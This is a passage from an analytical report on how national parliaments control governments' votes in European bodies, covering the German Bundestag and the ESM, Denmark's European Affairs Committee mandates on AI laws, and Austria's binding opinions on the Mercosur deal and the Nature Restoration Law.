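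The Court accepted secrecy as a reason to let the small committee approve one measure, the fund's purchase of bonds on the secondary market. Wolfgang Schäuble, the finance minister, and Peter Altmaier, a member of the Bundestag, persuaded the judges that such a purchase would fail if anyone even learned that the fund was planning it. Traders who knew could buy the bonds first and sell them to the fund at a higher price. The rules for classified papers protect what members discuss, but they cannot easily hide a meeting of 41 people.

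The Federal Constitutional Court refused the exception for credit lines and for loans to recapitalise banks. A country's request for a credit line would normally become public anyway, and the EFSF would lend a country money for its banks only after private investors and the country's own government had failed to raise enough capital.

The judges also objected that the committee largely decided for itself when it was responsible. Only a majority of the nine could reject a claim of urgency, and the full Bundestag had no effective way to take the matter back. The governing parties could have kept a decision from most opposition members. For the secret purchases still left to the committee, the Court required its membership to reflect the strength of each parliamentary group. The first nine members had not met this requirement, because the Free Democratic group had one seat too many. The government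 also had to inform the whole Bundestag as soon as the need for secrecy ended.

The government's argument about the old statute had some merit, since in September 2011 the Court had let the government act without prior consent for compelling reasons, and five months later the Court struck down most of an arrangement that at least gave nine members a vote. But the old exception covered individual emergencies, while the new law presumed urgency or secrecy for whole classes of measures, so the committee might have handled a large share of the EFSF's decisions.

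A supporter of the revised law told the Bundestag that the law gave the full chamber nearly all decisions on new aid programmes. The exception for bond purchases on the secondary market remains untested because neither the EFSF nor the ESM has made any. A joint AGI project would face the same problem of parliamentary control over any decisions it had to keep secret.

### The ESM financing act

When the permanent fund replaced the EFSF for new lending, the Bundestag wrote these rules into the *Act on Financial Participation in the European Stability Mechanism* (2012).

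| Who decides | On what | If there is no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bundestag | Help for a country in principle; the loan agreement and its conditions; changes in the ESM's capital or lending limit | Germany must vote no |
| Budget committee | New instruments within an existing programme; significant changes to its terms; some capital calls; lending and investment guidelines | Germany must vote no |
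| Budget committee, by opinion only | Payment of instalments under an agreed programme | Germany may still vote yes |
| Special panel of budget committee members | Secret bond purchases on the secondary market | Germany must vote no |

Where the act requires the Bundestag's approval, Germany's representative must take part in the vote and may not abstain. Taking part is mandatory because the ESM's voting rules would let the other members go ahead if Germany stayed away.

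The act also corrects faults that the judges had found in the nine-member committee. The special panel has substitutes, the government must give reasons for secrecy, and if the panel objects, the matter goes back to the full Bundestag or the budget committee. The full Bundestag can take over the budget committee's powers at any time by simple majority. The Bundestag has since amended the act, including in November 2014, when it passed the changes recorded in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des ESM-Finanzierungsgesetzes* (2014).

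In *Kein Geld ohne Parlament* (2012), the law professor Christian Calliess concluded that the ESM could take no decisions against the Bundestag's will, because the main decisions need its approval. His conclusion is true of new loans but overstates the Bundestag's control over calls on capital that Germany has already promised.

The Bundestag's control is also limited because finance ministers usually reach a political agreement in the Eurogroup, their informal meeting, before they vote as ESM governors. *Reichweite des Parlamentsvorbehalts gemäß § 4 Absatz 2 des Gesetzes* (2013), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), describes the duty to vote no as an effective veto but notes that it covers only votes in the ESM's own bodies. A German minister can therefore agree to a deal in the Eurogroup and then ask the Bundestag to accept or reject it. This is what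 Moravcsik meant by the government's power of initiative.

### Secrecy, liability and the danger of losing the vote

The Bundestag needs information to use its veto well, but the government kept it poorly informed while negotiating the ESM treaty. The Green parliamentary group sued, and on 19 June 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the government had violated the Bundestag's right to early and comprehensive information (*2 BvE 4/11*). That right covers EU matters, and the court applied it to the ESM because the treaty was so closely connected to EU law. But the Bundestag has no right to information while the government is still forming its own view.

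Ten days later, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat passed the laws on the ESM. Opponents asked the Court to stop the Federal President from signing them. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused on 12 September but set two conditions for ratification.

One condition concerned the amount Germany could owe. The financing act put Germany's share at about 190 billion euros, made up of 21.7 billion in paid-in capital and 168.3 billion in callable capital. The treaty limited each member's liability to its share, but it also let the ESM ask the other members for more if one failed to pay. Germany had to ensure that nobody could read this as raising its total liability without the German representative's consent.

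The Federal Constitutional Court's other condition was that Germany ensure the treaty's secrecy rules did not prevent anyone from fully informing both chambers. Those rules made the ESM's documents inviolable and bound its staff and board members to professional secrecy. The ESM's members confirmed both points in a joint declaration on 27 September, and Germany ratified the treaty that day.

In its final ruling, on 18 March 2014, the Court again upheld the ESM. This time the judges looked at the rule that suspends the voting rights of any member that does not pay. If Germany missed a capital call, the Bundestag would lose its veto when the fund was already in trouble. The Court therefore required Germany to budget so that it could always pay in full and on time.

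### The third Greek programme, August 2015

Greece asked the ESM for a loan on 8 July 2015. Its banks were closed, and three days earlier its voters had rejected the creditors' previous terms in a referendum. The Commission and the European Central Bank assessed the request, and the euro countries' leaders agreed on 13 July to open talks if Greece first passed several reforms.

The Bundestag then had to vote twice. On 17 July it interrupted its summer break to decide whether Germany could support aid to Greece in principle. 439 members voted yes, 119 voted no and 40 abstained. The ESM's governors approved the request in principle the same day. The Commission could then negotiate the conditions with Greece while the ESM prepared the loan agreement.

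The negotiators finished on 11 August. The Greek parliament accepted the terms on the morning of 14 August, and the Eurogroup endorsed them that evening. This left the Bundestag only a few days, because Greece had to repay about 3.2 billion euros to the European Central Bank on 20 August.

On 19 August the Bundestag approved a programme of up to 86 billion euros. Just over 450 members voted yes, 113 voted no and 18 abstained. More than 60 of the no votes came from Chancellor Merkel's own parliamentary group, but most of the Greens and her coalition partner, the Social Democrats, supported the programme. The governors approved it the same day, and the ESM paid out the first 13 billion euros on 20 August.

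The episode shows that a parliament can vote on a large rescue within days, as the Court had assumed in the case about the nine-member committee. It is weaker evidence that the Bundestag shaped the deal. By the second vote, rejecting the deal would probably have meant a Greek default and perhaps a Greek exit from the euro. The Bundestag was more likely to have had any influence earlier, because the negotiators knew that it had to approve the terms.

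The Bundestag's control also weakened after August. Many in Merkel's party wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to share in the lending, and the government said it expected the IMF to join. The IMF never lent to the programme, but the ESM kept paying instalments. For these payments, the act normally requires the government only to consider the budget committee's opinion. Greece eventually borrowed 61.9 billion euros, according to Zougla's *Ιστορικό ρεκόρ κερδοφορίας για τον ESM και θερμό «καλωσόρισμα» στη Βουλγαρία*, a Greek news report on the ESM's 2026 annual meeting.

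### Power over citizens of the debtor country

Critics object that this kind of control gives the parliaments of creditor countries power over people who cannot vote for them. In August 2015, seven months after Greek voters had replaced their own government, the Bundestag voted on conditions that affected Greek pensions, taxes and public property. The agreement also required the Greek government to agree relevant measures with its creditors before adopting them.

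Defenders reply that the Bundestag was deciding about German money, for which it answers to German voters. Greece had asked for the loan, and its own parliament accepted the terms. Without the German act, finance ministers would still have set conditions for Greece, but with less parliamentary control.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that the Bundestag should have stayed out of the decision, but a weaker answer to Greek concerns. The Greek parliament's consent counts for something, but the parliament had little room to refuse with the banks in trouble and a repayment due within days. The Bundestag's veto makes the German minister answerable to German voters without requiring him to consider the interests of Greek voters.

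One alternative would be to let a European body decide. In 2017 the European Commission proposed turning the ESM into a European Monetary Fund under EU law. *European Monetary Fund* (2018), an article in the *Austrian Law Journal*, points out that even Germany and France would have lost their vetoes under parts of this plan, because the Council would have decided by its own qualified majority. The Bundestag's power to order a no vote would then have mattered much less. Instead of adopting the plan, the governments amended the ESM treaty in 2021.

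### Italy and the ESM reform

The reform cannot take effect until every member has ratified it, so Italy can block it whatever its share of the capital. On 21 December 2023 the lower house of the Italian parliament rejected ratification by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions. Parliament was hardly restraining the government, since the prime minister's party, Brothers of Italy, voted against the bill. The League, another governing party, also voted against it, and a third, Forza Italia, abstained.

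The amended treaty would let the ESM lend to the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for restructuring or closing failing banks. According to Eunews' *Pierrakakis pushes for the banking union, which hinges on the ESM* (2026), about 80 billion euros should have been available for this lending from January 2022, and the main obstacle in Italy is the stricter terms for loans to governments.

Italy had still not ratified the reform in September 2026, when Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs both the Eurogroup and the ESM's Board of Governors, again appealed to it to do so. The other members have few ways to press Italy, because the treaty sets no deadline for ratification and the ESM can keep lending under the old rules. At the annual meeting, according to Zougla, Pierrakakis called Italy's position a missed opportunity, but said that ratification was Italy's decision and that the existing rules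 were more than enough for the ESM to do its job.

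## Denmark: ministers who must get a mandate before they negotiate

Danish ministers need a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they agree to any important EU law. The minister presents a negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee of the Folketing, Denmark's single-chamber parliament, and may negotiate on that basis unless a majority objects. Germany's strictest rules cover treaty changes and rescue loans, which the German government can usually block alone. The Danish rule also covers everyday EU laws, including those on artificial intelligence, on which the other governments can often outvote Denmark.

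The Danish Parliament was the first national parliament in Europe to have such a system, according to its publication *The European Affairs Committee*. By 2008 ten others had introduced something similar, mostly around the Baltic and in central Europe.

### A quarrel over pork prices

The Folketing first set up a committee on European affairs in August 1961, to follow the government's talks on joining the European Economic Community. Opponents of membership warned that Denmark would lose power to a supranational body. Schymik (2008) explains in *Der Europaausschuss des dänischen Folketing* that the committee let supporters promise that parliament would keep some control. Danes voted to join on 2 October 1972, and the Folketing passed the accession act the next day.

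The act only required the government to inform a committee about proposed Council decisions that would apply directly in Denmark or that the Folketing would have to help carry out. It gave the committee no power to block anything. Legislators left out the details so that the committee could adapt its methods as European cooperation developed.

Denmark joined the European Communities in January 1973, and within weeks its agriculture minister, Ib Frederiksen, was in trouble over a Council negotiation on the price of pork, one of the country's main exports. Accounts differ on what he had done wrong. According to Schymik, the centre-right opposition accused him of not informing the Folketing properly. Olesen, who has represented the Danish parliament in Brussels, says in *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective?* that a majority of the parties rejected the deal itself. The political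 scientist Erik Damgaard adds in dizie.eu's *Commissione per gli affari europei del Parlamento danese* (2012) that the opposition proposed a vote of no confidence.

The parties then agreed on stricter rules, which the committee set out in a report on 29 March 1973. Before the Council takes a decision of major significance, the government must present its negotiating position to the committee. If the committee finds no majority against the position, the government negotiates on that basis. The committee also wrote that the procedure should protect both the Folketing's influence and the government's freedom to negotiate.

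The rules lasted because Danish governments rarely have a majority. Under the constitution, a government can take office without majority support, but it cannot stay if a majority turns against it. Damgaard counted only one majority government between 1971 and 2012, from January 1993 to September 1994. The others needed votes from other parties, and the parties that disliked European integration wanted as much control over it as they could get. Olesen points out that right-wing governments often relied on the far right for domestic policy, and left-wing governments on the far left. Neither ally supported the EU, so governments had to seek support from other parties on EU matters.

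Governments also benefited from having a mandate. Without one, a minister could agree to a directive that the Folketing then refused to implement, which could bring down the government. According to Olesen, parties that do not object to a negotiating position also agree to support the legislation that follows from it. A Danish minority government gains little from using international bodies to escape its parliament, as Moravcsik argues governments do, because it will soon need votes from the same parties.

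The mandate rule rests on the committee's reports, which the government accepts as agreements. It is still not in the constitution or the accession act, and the Foreign Ministry has insisted that even the committee's minutes create no constitutional obligation. A minister who ignores a mandate therefore risks a vote of no confidence more than a lawsuit. Opposition majorities have used the same threat outside the EU, most famously to make the government register dissents in NATO in the 1980s.

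### How the AI Act reached the committee

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021. The Danish government put its negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee more than a year later, on 3 June 2022.

Civil servants work on such a proposal first. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Decision procedure in Denmark and the EU* describes how, when a proposal reaches one of the Council's working groups, a special committee of officials assesses its likely effects and presents a preliminary Danish position. A second group of officials coordinates the ministries, and a committee of ministers settles the government's policy. Parliament's committee comes last, by which time Danish diplomats are already negotiating in Brussels on written instructions from Copenhagen.

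The government also decides how important the proposal is. It must inform the committee about matters of "considerable importance", but it needs a mandate only for those of "major significance". Schymik found that in doubtful cases governments regularly chose to consult the committee, although this discretion could make it easy to avoid doing so.

Members learn about a proposal mainly through government memoranda. The first is due within four weeks of the Council receiving the proposal in Danish. It must summarise the proposal in plain language, explain how it would affect Danish law, the economy and the environment, and give the government's provisional view. As far as possible, it also sets out other countries' views. A collected memorandum, due eight days before the committee discusses a Council meeting, updates this information so that members can prepare by reading a single document.

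The government wrote its first memorandum on the AI Act on 28 June 2021 and updated it on 8 October, according to Folketinget's *Forslag til forordning om kunstig intelligens* (2021). It produced another version on 17 May 2022, then revised it, marking the changes in bold italics. The 37-page revision contained a draft negotiating position (Folketinget, 2022).

The minister presents the position orally, normally on the Friday before the Council meets. In 2008 members usually did not know the position's exact terms until the minister spoke, though for the AI Act they could read a draft in advance. Members then question the minister, and each party's EU spokesperson says whether the party objects. Ministers often consult the parties beforehand, and can change the position during the meeting to avoid a majority against it.

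The committee can reject a minister's position but cannot impose one of its own. A minister whose position is rejected has to come back with a new one. The government must also seek a new mandate if the EU proposal later changes fundamentally.

The committee has had to move this procedure to an earlier stage. Governments used to ask for a mandate when a proposal appeared on the Council's agenda, but by then the Council and the European Parliament had often settled the text. Since 2006 the government has had to ask before it fixes the Danish position. For the AI Act, the committee met six months before the Council adopted its position in December 2022.

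### Counting to 90

The Folketing has 179 seats, so a majority is 90. The committee has 17 full members, but each party's spokesperson speaks for all the party's seats in parliament, and the chair adds up the seats of the parties that object.

Only an explicit objection counts against the government's position. Schymik notes that a party is treated as not opposed if it criticises the position, says nothing or stays away. According to Folketingets Europaudvalg's *Beslutningsreferat fra møde i Europaudvalget fredag den 3. juni 2022* (2022), four parties had no members on the committee when it dealt with the AI Act. They therefore could not add to the count against the government.

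For example, the minority government that Mette Frederiksen formed in June 2026 has four parties with 82 seats. If it wants to support an EU law and all six right-wing opposition parties object, they have only 77 seats between them, so the minister gets the mandate. If the left-wing Red–Green Alliance also objects, the total rises to 88. The minister still gets the mandate, even though the objecting parties have more seats than the government. If the Alternative, a green party with five seats, joins them, the total reaches 93 and the position fails.

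The eight Danish parties outside the government together hold those 93 seats. The smallest, the Citizens' Party, has four, so any seven of them hold at most 89. Unless the members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands join in, all eight parties have to object to stop a position. A rule requiring 90 seats in favour would be much harder on the government, which would have to win over at least eight more members each time.

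The committee is even less likely to stop a minister from a majority government. Frederiksen's previous government, which took office in December 2022, had 89 seats and could usually rely on some of the four members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The nine other Danish parties had 86 seats after the election, so they could not stop the minister even if they all objected. Damgaard had predicted that the committee would become less important if majority government returned.

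If members of the Folketing say nothing, the Danish government therefore gets its mandate, whereas the German government needs the Bundestag to approve a rescue loan. To block a Danish mandate, opponents have to notice the problem and agree with one another in time.

### A minister who might want to vote no

The committee's session on the AI Liability Directive shows how much a mandate settles. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have given claimants easier access to evidence and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a fault in an AI system had caused the damage. Negotiations stalled while the EU finished the AI Act and a new directive on product liability, and the Hungarian presidency of the Council revived them in 2024.

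On 29 November 2024 Caroline Stage, the digital affairs minister, asked for a mandate. She doubted that the proposal was still needed, since the other two laws now covered much of the same subject matter. Folketingets Europaudvalg's *Referat af 11. europaudvalgsmøde* (2024) records the position and the argument that followed.

A Danish government can attach "weight", "great weight" or "decisive weight" to each point in its negotiating position. Stage attached great weight to three points: that the presumptions should apply only to uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, that the directive should follow that act's risk-based approach, and that it should overlap as little as possible with national liability law and not impose unnecessary costs on authorities and companies. She attached ordinary weight to three others, such as keeping the economic cost in proportion to the benefits. She attached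 decisive weight to none, but said that the government would vote no if the overall result was unsatisfactory.

Alex Ahrendtsen of the Danish People's Party objected that, under the committee's practice, a minister could vote no only if the mandate gave some point decisive weight, and otherwise had to come back for a revised mandate. "It is, after all, the committee that gives the mandate, not the government," he told Stage. She replied that she was new but believed that three demands of great weight could together justify a no.

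Henrik Møller, a Social Democrat and the committee's vice-chair, objected that if a minister without a decisive demand had to vote yes, as Ahrendtsen's reading implied, the committee would be letting her approve anything. But a country that announced a decisive demand early might put itself outside the negotiations. Søren Søndergaard of the Red–Green Alliance thought the dispute premature, and said the committee would have some long meetings with the minister afterwards if she voted no without asking.

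The chair, Brigitte Klintskov Jerkel, could not settle what the weights meant, but only the Denmark Democrats, the Danish People's Party and one independent member had spoken against the position. Together they held about 20 seats, based on the 2022 election. The chair therefore gave Stage the mandate. She added that if Stage decided not to vote yes, the committee expected her to return with a revised position, provided she knew in good time before the vote.

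The Danish People's Party and the Denmark Democrats wanted tougher wording, but Stage refused to change the position that day. She promised written answers on whether other laws covered low-risk AI, which Søndergaard had made a condition of his party's support. Christian Friis Bach, whose party Venstre belonged to the government, noted that she had sounded more critical than her text, but said that Venstre naturally backed it. A minister without a majority might have had to concede more.

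After more than 50 years, experienced members still disagreed about when a mandate allows a minister to vote no. This case did not settle the question, because the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and the Council did not vote on it.

### How much the committee influences ministers

Schymik found no documented case, up to 2008, in which the committee had refused a mandate. He argued that the committee's influence came mainly from dialogue. Ministers have to defend their position in person, can adjust it during the meeting, and have a reason to drop ideas the committee would reject. Mogens Lykketoft, a former foreign minister, said in 2001 that only a fool did not fear the committee.

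An absence of refusals could mean that ministers anticipate objections well, or that members let almost everything through. Schymik recognised this and left the size of the effect to further research. The counting rule makes the second explanation easier to believe than the committee's reputation suggests, because members can object strongly and still fall far short of 90.

A draft directive on traineeships suggests how a mandate can work without any refusal. In September 2024 the employment minister, Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, presented a position that attached decisive weight to exempting traineeships that form part of formal education. In November she told the committee that the presidency had met the Danish demands and that she was ready to vote for the text. Other countries also wanted a narrower directive, so the result cannot be credited to the committee alone. But the mandate gave her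 a clear test for the new text, and members could see whether she applied it.

Critics often say that members have too much to do. The committee held 44 meetings in the parliamentary year 2000–01, while Folketing committees averaged 24. In 1992–93, 44 percent of its meetings lasted more than two hours, compared with 4 percent in other committees. It has a larger staff than the others, but many EU laws are technical, and members may lack the time or the expertise to judge them. Olesen says that the committee has 29 members, counting substitutes, but that in practice one person from each party attends and deals with everything. At the November 2024 session, the employment minister had 11 agenda items for a Council meeting, and the minutes record one question.

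The timing of the mandate is a more serious weakness. Much of the negotiation happens in the Council's working groups, before the member states' ambassadors take over. The government doesn't need a mandate until it is about to fix its position among the ambassadors, when, as Olesen puts it, the talks are almost over. Sometimes it misses even that deadline. In February 2008 it asked for mandates on eight items that the ambassadors had already agreed and the Council would adopt without debate. The committee complained, and the government apologised and blamed the speed of the Slovenian presidency.

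In 2020 the committee set up a reform group, which included a former foreign minister and a former European commissioner. It reported in October 2021, according to the Danish Parliament. Olesen writes that the group proposed that the specialised committees, such as those for justice or business, issue a general mandate seven weeks after the Commission publishes a proposal. The government would seek a more specific mandate after about three months. The group also wanted party leaders to choose Denmark's main European priorities and each committee to appoint a member to follow a proposal from the start.

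On that timetable, the Folketing would have discussed a detailed position on the AI Act in the summer of 2021, almost a year earlier than it did. The Folketing has since decided that specialised committees must take part in the EU matters it prioritises. This addresses some of the criticism, but other proposals still follow the old procedure.

### Finland's Grand Committee

Finland involves its parliament earlier. Its constitution obliges the government to send parliament the EU proposals that would otherwise be for parliament to decide. Specialised committees examine them and give their opinions to the Grand Committee, which speaks for parliament on most EU business. Schymik reported in 2008 that the Finnish government had to ask for a mandate when a matter reached the agenda of a Council working group. In Denmark, civil servants hold their first meeting at that stage. Finnish governments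 usually have a majority, so the explanation given for Denmark, that ministers consult because they fear defeat, cannot account for the strength of the Finnish system. Early consultation may suit the governing parties' own members, who can influence a text before their ministers commit to it.

### Sweden's EU committee

Sweden's arrangement is closer to the Danish one. The government consults parliament's EU committee shortly before the Council meets. Riksdagen's *EU-nämndens sammanträde* (2026), the agenda for Friday 10 July 2026, lists three Council meetings, two of them on the following Monday. For each, the government first reported on the previous meeting and then gave "information and consultation" on the next. A minister appeared for only one of the three, and state secretaries, who rank below ministers, appeared for the other two, on foreign affairs and agriculture. The committee's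 advice is not legally binding, but governments are expected to follow it. If members objected, the weekend left little time to renegotiate before the Monday meetings.

### The Danish committee in 2026

Denmark's return to minority government in June 2026 restored the opposition's ability to block a mandate, at least in theory. The new government came more than two months after the March election. The Folketing had already distributed the posts on the European Affairs Committee in April, along with those on the finance and foreign policy committees, according to B.T.'s *Resterende poster er uddelt på færre udvalg i Folketinget* (2026). The European Affairs Committee's chair is Steffen Holme Helledie, a newly elected member from the Social Liberals, a governing party. His deputy is Mette Thiesen of the Danish People's Party.

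In June the Folketing also reduced its standing committees from 30 to 20, mostly by merging them. Søren Gade, then its speaker, hoped this would make members' work less stressful. The reforms since 2021 depend on specialised committees finding time for European business. If members have fewer meetings to attend, the change could help them follow EU proposals, but each merged committee also has more subjects to cover.

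Attendance remains a problem. B.T.'s *Statsministeren ventede forgæves på politikere i Europa-udvalget* (2026) reported that on 7 October 2026 Frederiksen waited for the members of the European Affairs Committee, but they did not come and the meeting was called off. Olesen says that prime ministers brief the committee before EU summits but do not ask it for a mandate, because summits do not pass laws. The cancellation therefore probably did not delay a mandate, but members lost a chance to question the prime minister.

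## Austria: a binding instruction that was outvoted and one that was disobeyed

Austria's parliament can order a minister to vote a particular way in the Council of the EU, and the country's nine provinces can do the same if they act together. An Austrian committee can write the position itself, whereas the Danish committee can only accept or reject the one a minister brings to it. In January 2026 Austria followed an instruction from parliament and voted against a trade agreement, but was outvoted. In June 2024 an Austrian minister cast the deciding vote for an environmental law, although her opponents held that an instruction from the provinces bound her.

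### Opinions that bind a minister

Austria's constitution sets the rules, which the Austrian Parliament's *EU-Taschenbuch* (2019) prints in German and English. Article 23e requires ministers to tell both chambers of parliament about every EU project without delay and to let them state an opinion. Some opinions of the National Council, the elected lower house, bind the minister in negotiations and votes. The Federal Council, which represents the provinces in parliament, can issue binding opinions in fewer cases. Article 23d gives the provinces themselves a similar power over subjects on which they legislate, such as nature conservation.

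| Who gives the opinion | Subject of the EU proposal | When the minister may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| National Council | Binding acts that would affect federal laws | For compelling reasons of integration and foreign policy, after bringing the matter back to the National Council |
| National Council | Binding acts that would require constitutional provisions | As above, and only if the National Council does not object within an appropriate time |
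| Federal Council | Binding acts that would require constitutional provisions curtailing the provinces' powers | For the same compelling reasons, and only if the Federal Council does not object within an appropriate time |
| Provinces, in a uniform opinion | Matters on which the provinces legislate | For the same compelling reasons, which the provinces must hear without delay |

A minister who wants to depart from an ordinary opinion of the National Council has to consult it again but doesn't need its consent. The minister is also the first to judge whether the reasons for departing are compelling, and doesn't have to explain them to parliament until after the vote. Germany's government may depart from an opinion of the Bundestag for "important" reasons of the same kind, so the two countries differ less on everyday EU laws than the word "binding" suggests.

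If the National Council says nothing, an Austrian minister may vote either way, whereas Germany votes no by default on treaty changes and rescue loans. Austria makes an exception for the general bridging clause, which lets the EU's leaders replace unanimity with majority voting. The chancellor may agree to that only after both chambers authorise it by two-thirds of the votes cast.

The constitution lets the National Council's Main Committee issue binding opinions without a meeting of the full chamber. The committee can delegate this power to a standing subcommittee. A small group of members can therefore set the country's position, as one did on the trade agreement.

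### The 2019 instruction to reject the Mercosur agreement

In June 2019 the European Commission reached a political agreement on trade with Mercosur, the South American bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Austria's government had lost a confidence vote in May, and a caretaker cabinet of experts was in office ahead of an election due on 29 September. The parties had no coalition partners to consider.

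On 18 September the subcommittee on EU affairs debated four draft opinions, which the Austrian Parliament's *Beratungen des Ständigen Unterausschusses des Hauptausschusses in Angelegenheiten der Europäischen Union* (2019) records in full. The Social Democrats and JETZT, a small opposition party, wanted the government to instruct its representative to reject the agreement in every EU vote. The right-wing Freedom Party wanted ministers to take all measures to prevent the agreement from being concluded. The conservative People's Party proposed only refusing to sign it in its present form. The liberal party NEOS wanted Austria to make its consent depend on tough sanctions for breaking environmental standards.

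Every party except NEOS voted for the first two drafts, which passed. Only the People's Party supported its own text. Its opponents called that text a back door because it would have let a later government approve the deal once a final version existed. Gudrun Kugler of the People's Party objected that her opponents apparently wanted to break off the talks, which would not get them the higher standards they were asking for. Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, suspected that the People's Party opposed the deal only because of the election campaign.

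The members had reason to think they were using a veto. The economy minister told them this was a "mixed" agreement, which needs the consent of national parliaments because it covers powers that the member states have kept. BRF, a Belgian broadcaster, reported that the Council would have to be unanimous, so Austria could stop the agreement alone.

### How Austria lost its veto

The Commission later split the deal into two agreements. The partnership agreement covers politics and cooperation as well as trade, and every member state still has to ratify it. The interim trade agreement covers trade, on which the EU can act without the national parliaments, and the Council can approve it by qualified majority. The members who decided in 2019 how Austria would vote had no control over which voting rule would apply.

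In a parliamentary question, Freedom Party members called the split a "putsch" against the member states' democratic say. A defender of the split could answer that Austria accepted majority voting on trade when it ratified the EU's treaties. But there is a gap in the Austrian rules. The chancellor needs parliament's approval to give up unanimity through the bridging clause, but no such rule applies when the Commission splits an agreement, which also removes Austria's veto over part of it.

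By 2025 part of the Austrian government wanted the Mercosur deal. Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, the economy minister, backed it in April, and Chancellor Christian Stocker said conditions had changed and a solution would be found. Opposition members replied, in a motion published by the Austrian Parliament, that the 2019 opinion bound Austrian governments beyond the parliamentary term in which the committee adopted it. Norbert Totschnig, the agriculture minister, agreed with them, according to VOL.AT's *Stocker and Meinl-Reisinger want to review Mercosur Agreement*.

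The instruction's wording probably helped the agreement's opponents. If the committee had adopted the People's Party's draft, ministers could have argued that the 2026 text was no longer the one the committee had rejected. That argument was much harder to make because the committee had ordered them to oppose the agreement in all votes.

The member states' ambassadors voted in Brussels on 9 January 2026, and the Council then completed the decision by written procedure. Twenty-one governments voted in favour, Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland voted against, and Belgium abstained, according to RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote*.

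### Why a small country's no seldom blocks a decision

The Council's usual qualified majority requires 55 percent of the member states, meaning at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Only votes in favour count towards these thresholds, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot stop a proposal that everyone else supports, even though they have nearly half the EU's population.

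Austria has about 9 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, or 2 percent. If at least 15 other states support a proposal, Austria can change the result only when those states have between 63 and 65 percent of the population, because its vote would then bring them to the required 65 percent. Austria can also be decisive as the fifteenth state in favour, but the population test is usually harder to meet. Small members of a joint AGI project would face similar odds if the project weighted votes by population or capital.

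The five governments that opposed the Mercosur agreement, together with Belgium, represented about 141 million people, or 31 percent of the EU's population. The supporters therefore had about 69 percent, four points more than they needed. If Austria had voted yes, they would have had about 71 percent.

Italy, by contrast, has about 59 million inhabitants, or 13 percent of the EU's population. Without its support, the yes side would have fallen to about 56 percent and lost. In December 2025 the text failed to reach a qualified majority, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had to postpone the signing. She then offered budgetary and regulatory changes on agriculture to win Italy over, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*. Italy voted yes in January.

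Italy's success lends some support to Kugler's objection. A government that can still vote yes can offer its vote in return for concessions, while Austria's instruction left its ministers nothing to offer. But even with a flexible mandate, Austria would have won less than Italy, because it has less than a sixth of Italy's population.

The instruction did determine Austria's vote. More than six years after it was issued, Austria voted against the deal, under a government whose economy minister had favoured it. It is harder to judge how difficult it was for the government to obey. Because Italy supported the deal, ministers could vote no to please farmers and still expect Austrian exporters to get the agreement. Nobody knows whether they would have obeyed if Austria's vote had decided whether the deal was blocked.

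It is also hard to check whether ministers did everything else the committee had asked. On 21 January the European Parliament decided to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the deal was compatible with the treaties. Materie's *Mercosur*, an opinion piece in favour of the agreement, puts the majority at ten votes and the possible delay at up to two years. Member states may also request such a ruling, and the Freedom Party complained that the Austrian government and its majority in the National Council had resisted doing so. One could therefore argue that ministers had not met the demand in one of the 2019 opinions to take "all measures" against the agreement. A parliament has no clear test for whether ministers have met such a demand, whereas anyone can look up how a country voted.

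The request does not necessarily delay the whole partnership agreement. Under the decision of the Council of the EU (2026), parts of the agreement can apply provisionally before the member states have ratified it.

### The minister who voted yes

The Nature Restoration Law commits the EU to restoring 20 percent of its land and sea by 2030. Austria's provinces are responsible for nature conservation, and in November 2022 they adopted a uniform opinion against the draft. They adopted another in May 2023, after the text changed. What followed shows how an Austrian minister can treat a binding opinion. Because these opinions came from the provincial governments and not from parliament, the case does not show how a minister would treat an instruction from the National Council.

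Leonore Gewessler, the environment minister, belonged to the Greens, the junior partner in a coalition with the People's Party. She strongly supported the law but abstained because of the provinces' opinion. On 11 June 2024 the government of Vienna, one of the nine provinces, decided to support the law after all. On 16 June Gewessler announced that she would vote for it.

Chancellor Karl Nehammer of the People's Party tried to stop Gewessler by writing to the Belgian government, which then held the Council's presidency. According to ARC2020, a rural policy network, he wrote that Austria had already given notice that it would abstain. He cited the provinces' binding opinion and the lack of agreement within the federal government. Gewessler wrote back that he had misrepresented Austrian law.

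The ministers voted on 17 June. Twenty states, representing 66 percent of the EU's population, voted in favour, according to Agence Europe's *Council of European Union formally adopts regulation on nature restoration* (2024). Six voted against, and Belgium abstained. Without Austria's 2 percent, the supporters would still have had 19 states, more than the required 15, but only about 64 percent of the population, which was below the threshold. The law would therefore have failed if Gewessler had abstained again. Greece and Portugal, which also voted yes, are slightly larger than Austria, so either could also have blocked the law, but nobody disputed their votes.

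### Did the provinces' opinion still bind her?

Nehammer called the vote unlawful, but Quaritsch and Nigl (2024) disagree in *Austria's Action for Annulment*. They point out that an Austrian chancellor, unlike a German one, cannot give orders to ministers, and that the law on federal ministries made Gewessler responsible for the environment. The lack of cabinet agreement therefore did not remove her right to vote. The provinces' opinion was the stronger argument against her.

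That opinion still stood after Vienna changed its mind. For a uniform opinion, at least five provinces must agree and none may object. The provinces can change an adopted opinion only by the same procedure, and they had not done so.

Gewessler relied instead on changes to the draft law. A uniform opinion loses its effect if the proposal it refers to changes, and the draft had changed substantially since May 2023. She told the Council that the new text met the provinces' concerns about landowners, farmers and food security. Quaritsch and Nigl are persuaded that the provinces had to renew their opinion to keep it binding, and conclude that she probably did not violate the constitution.

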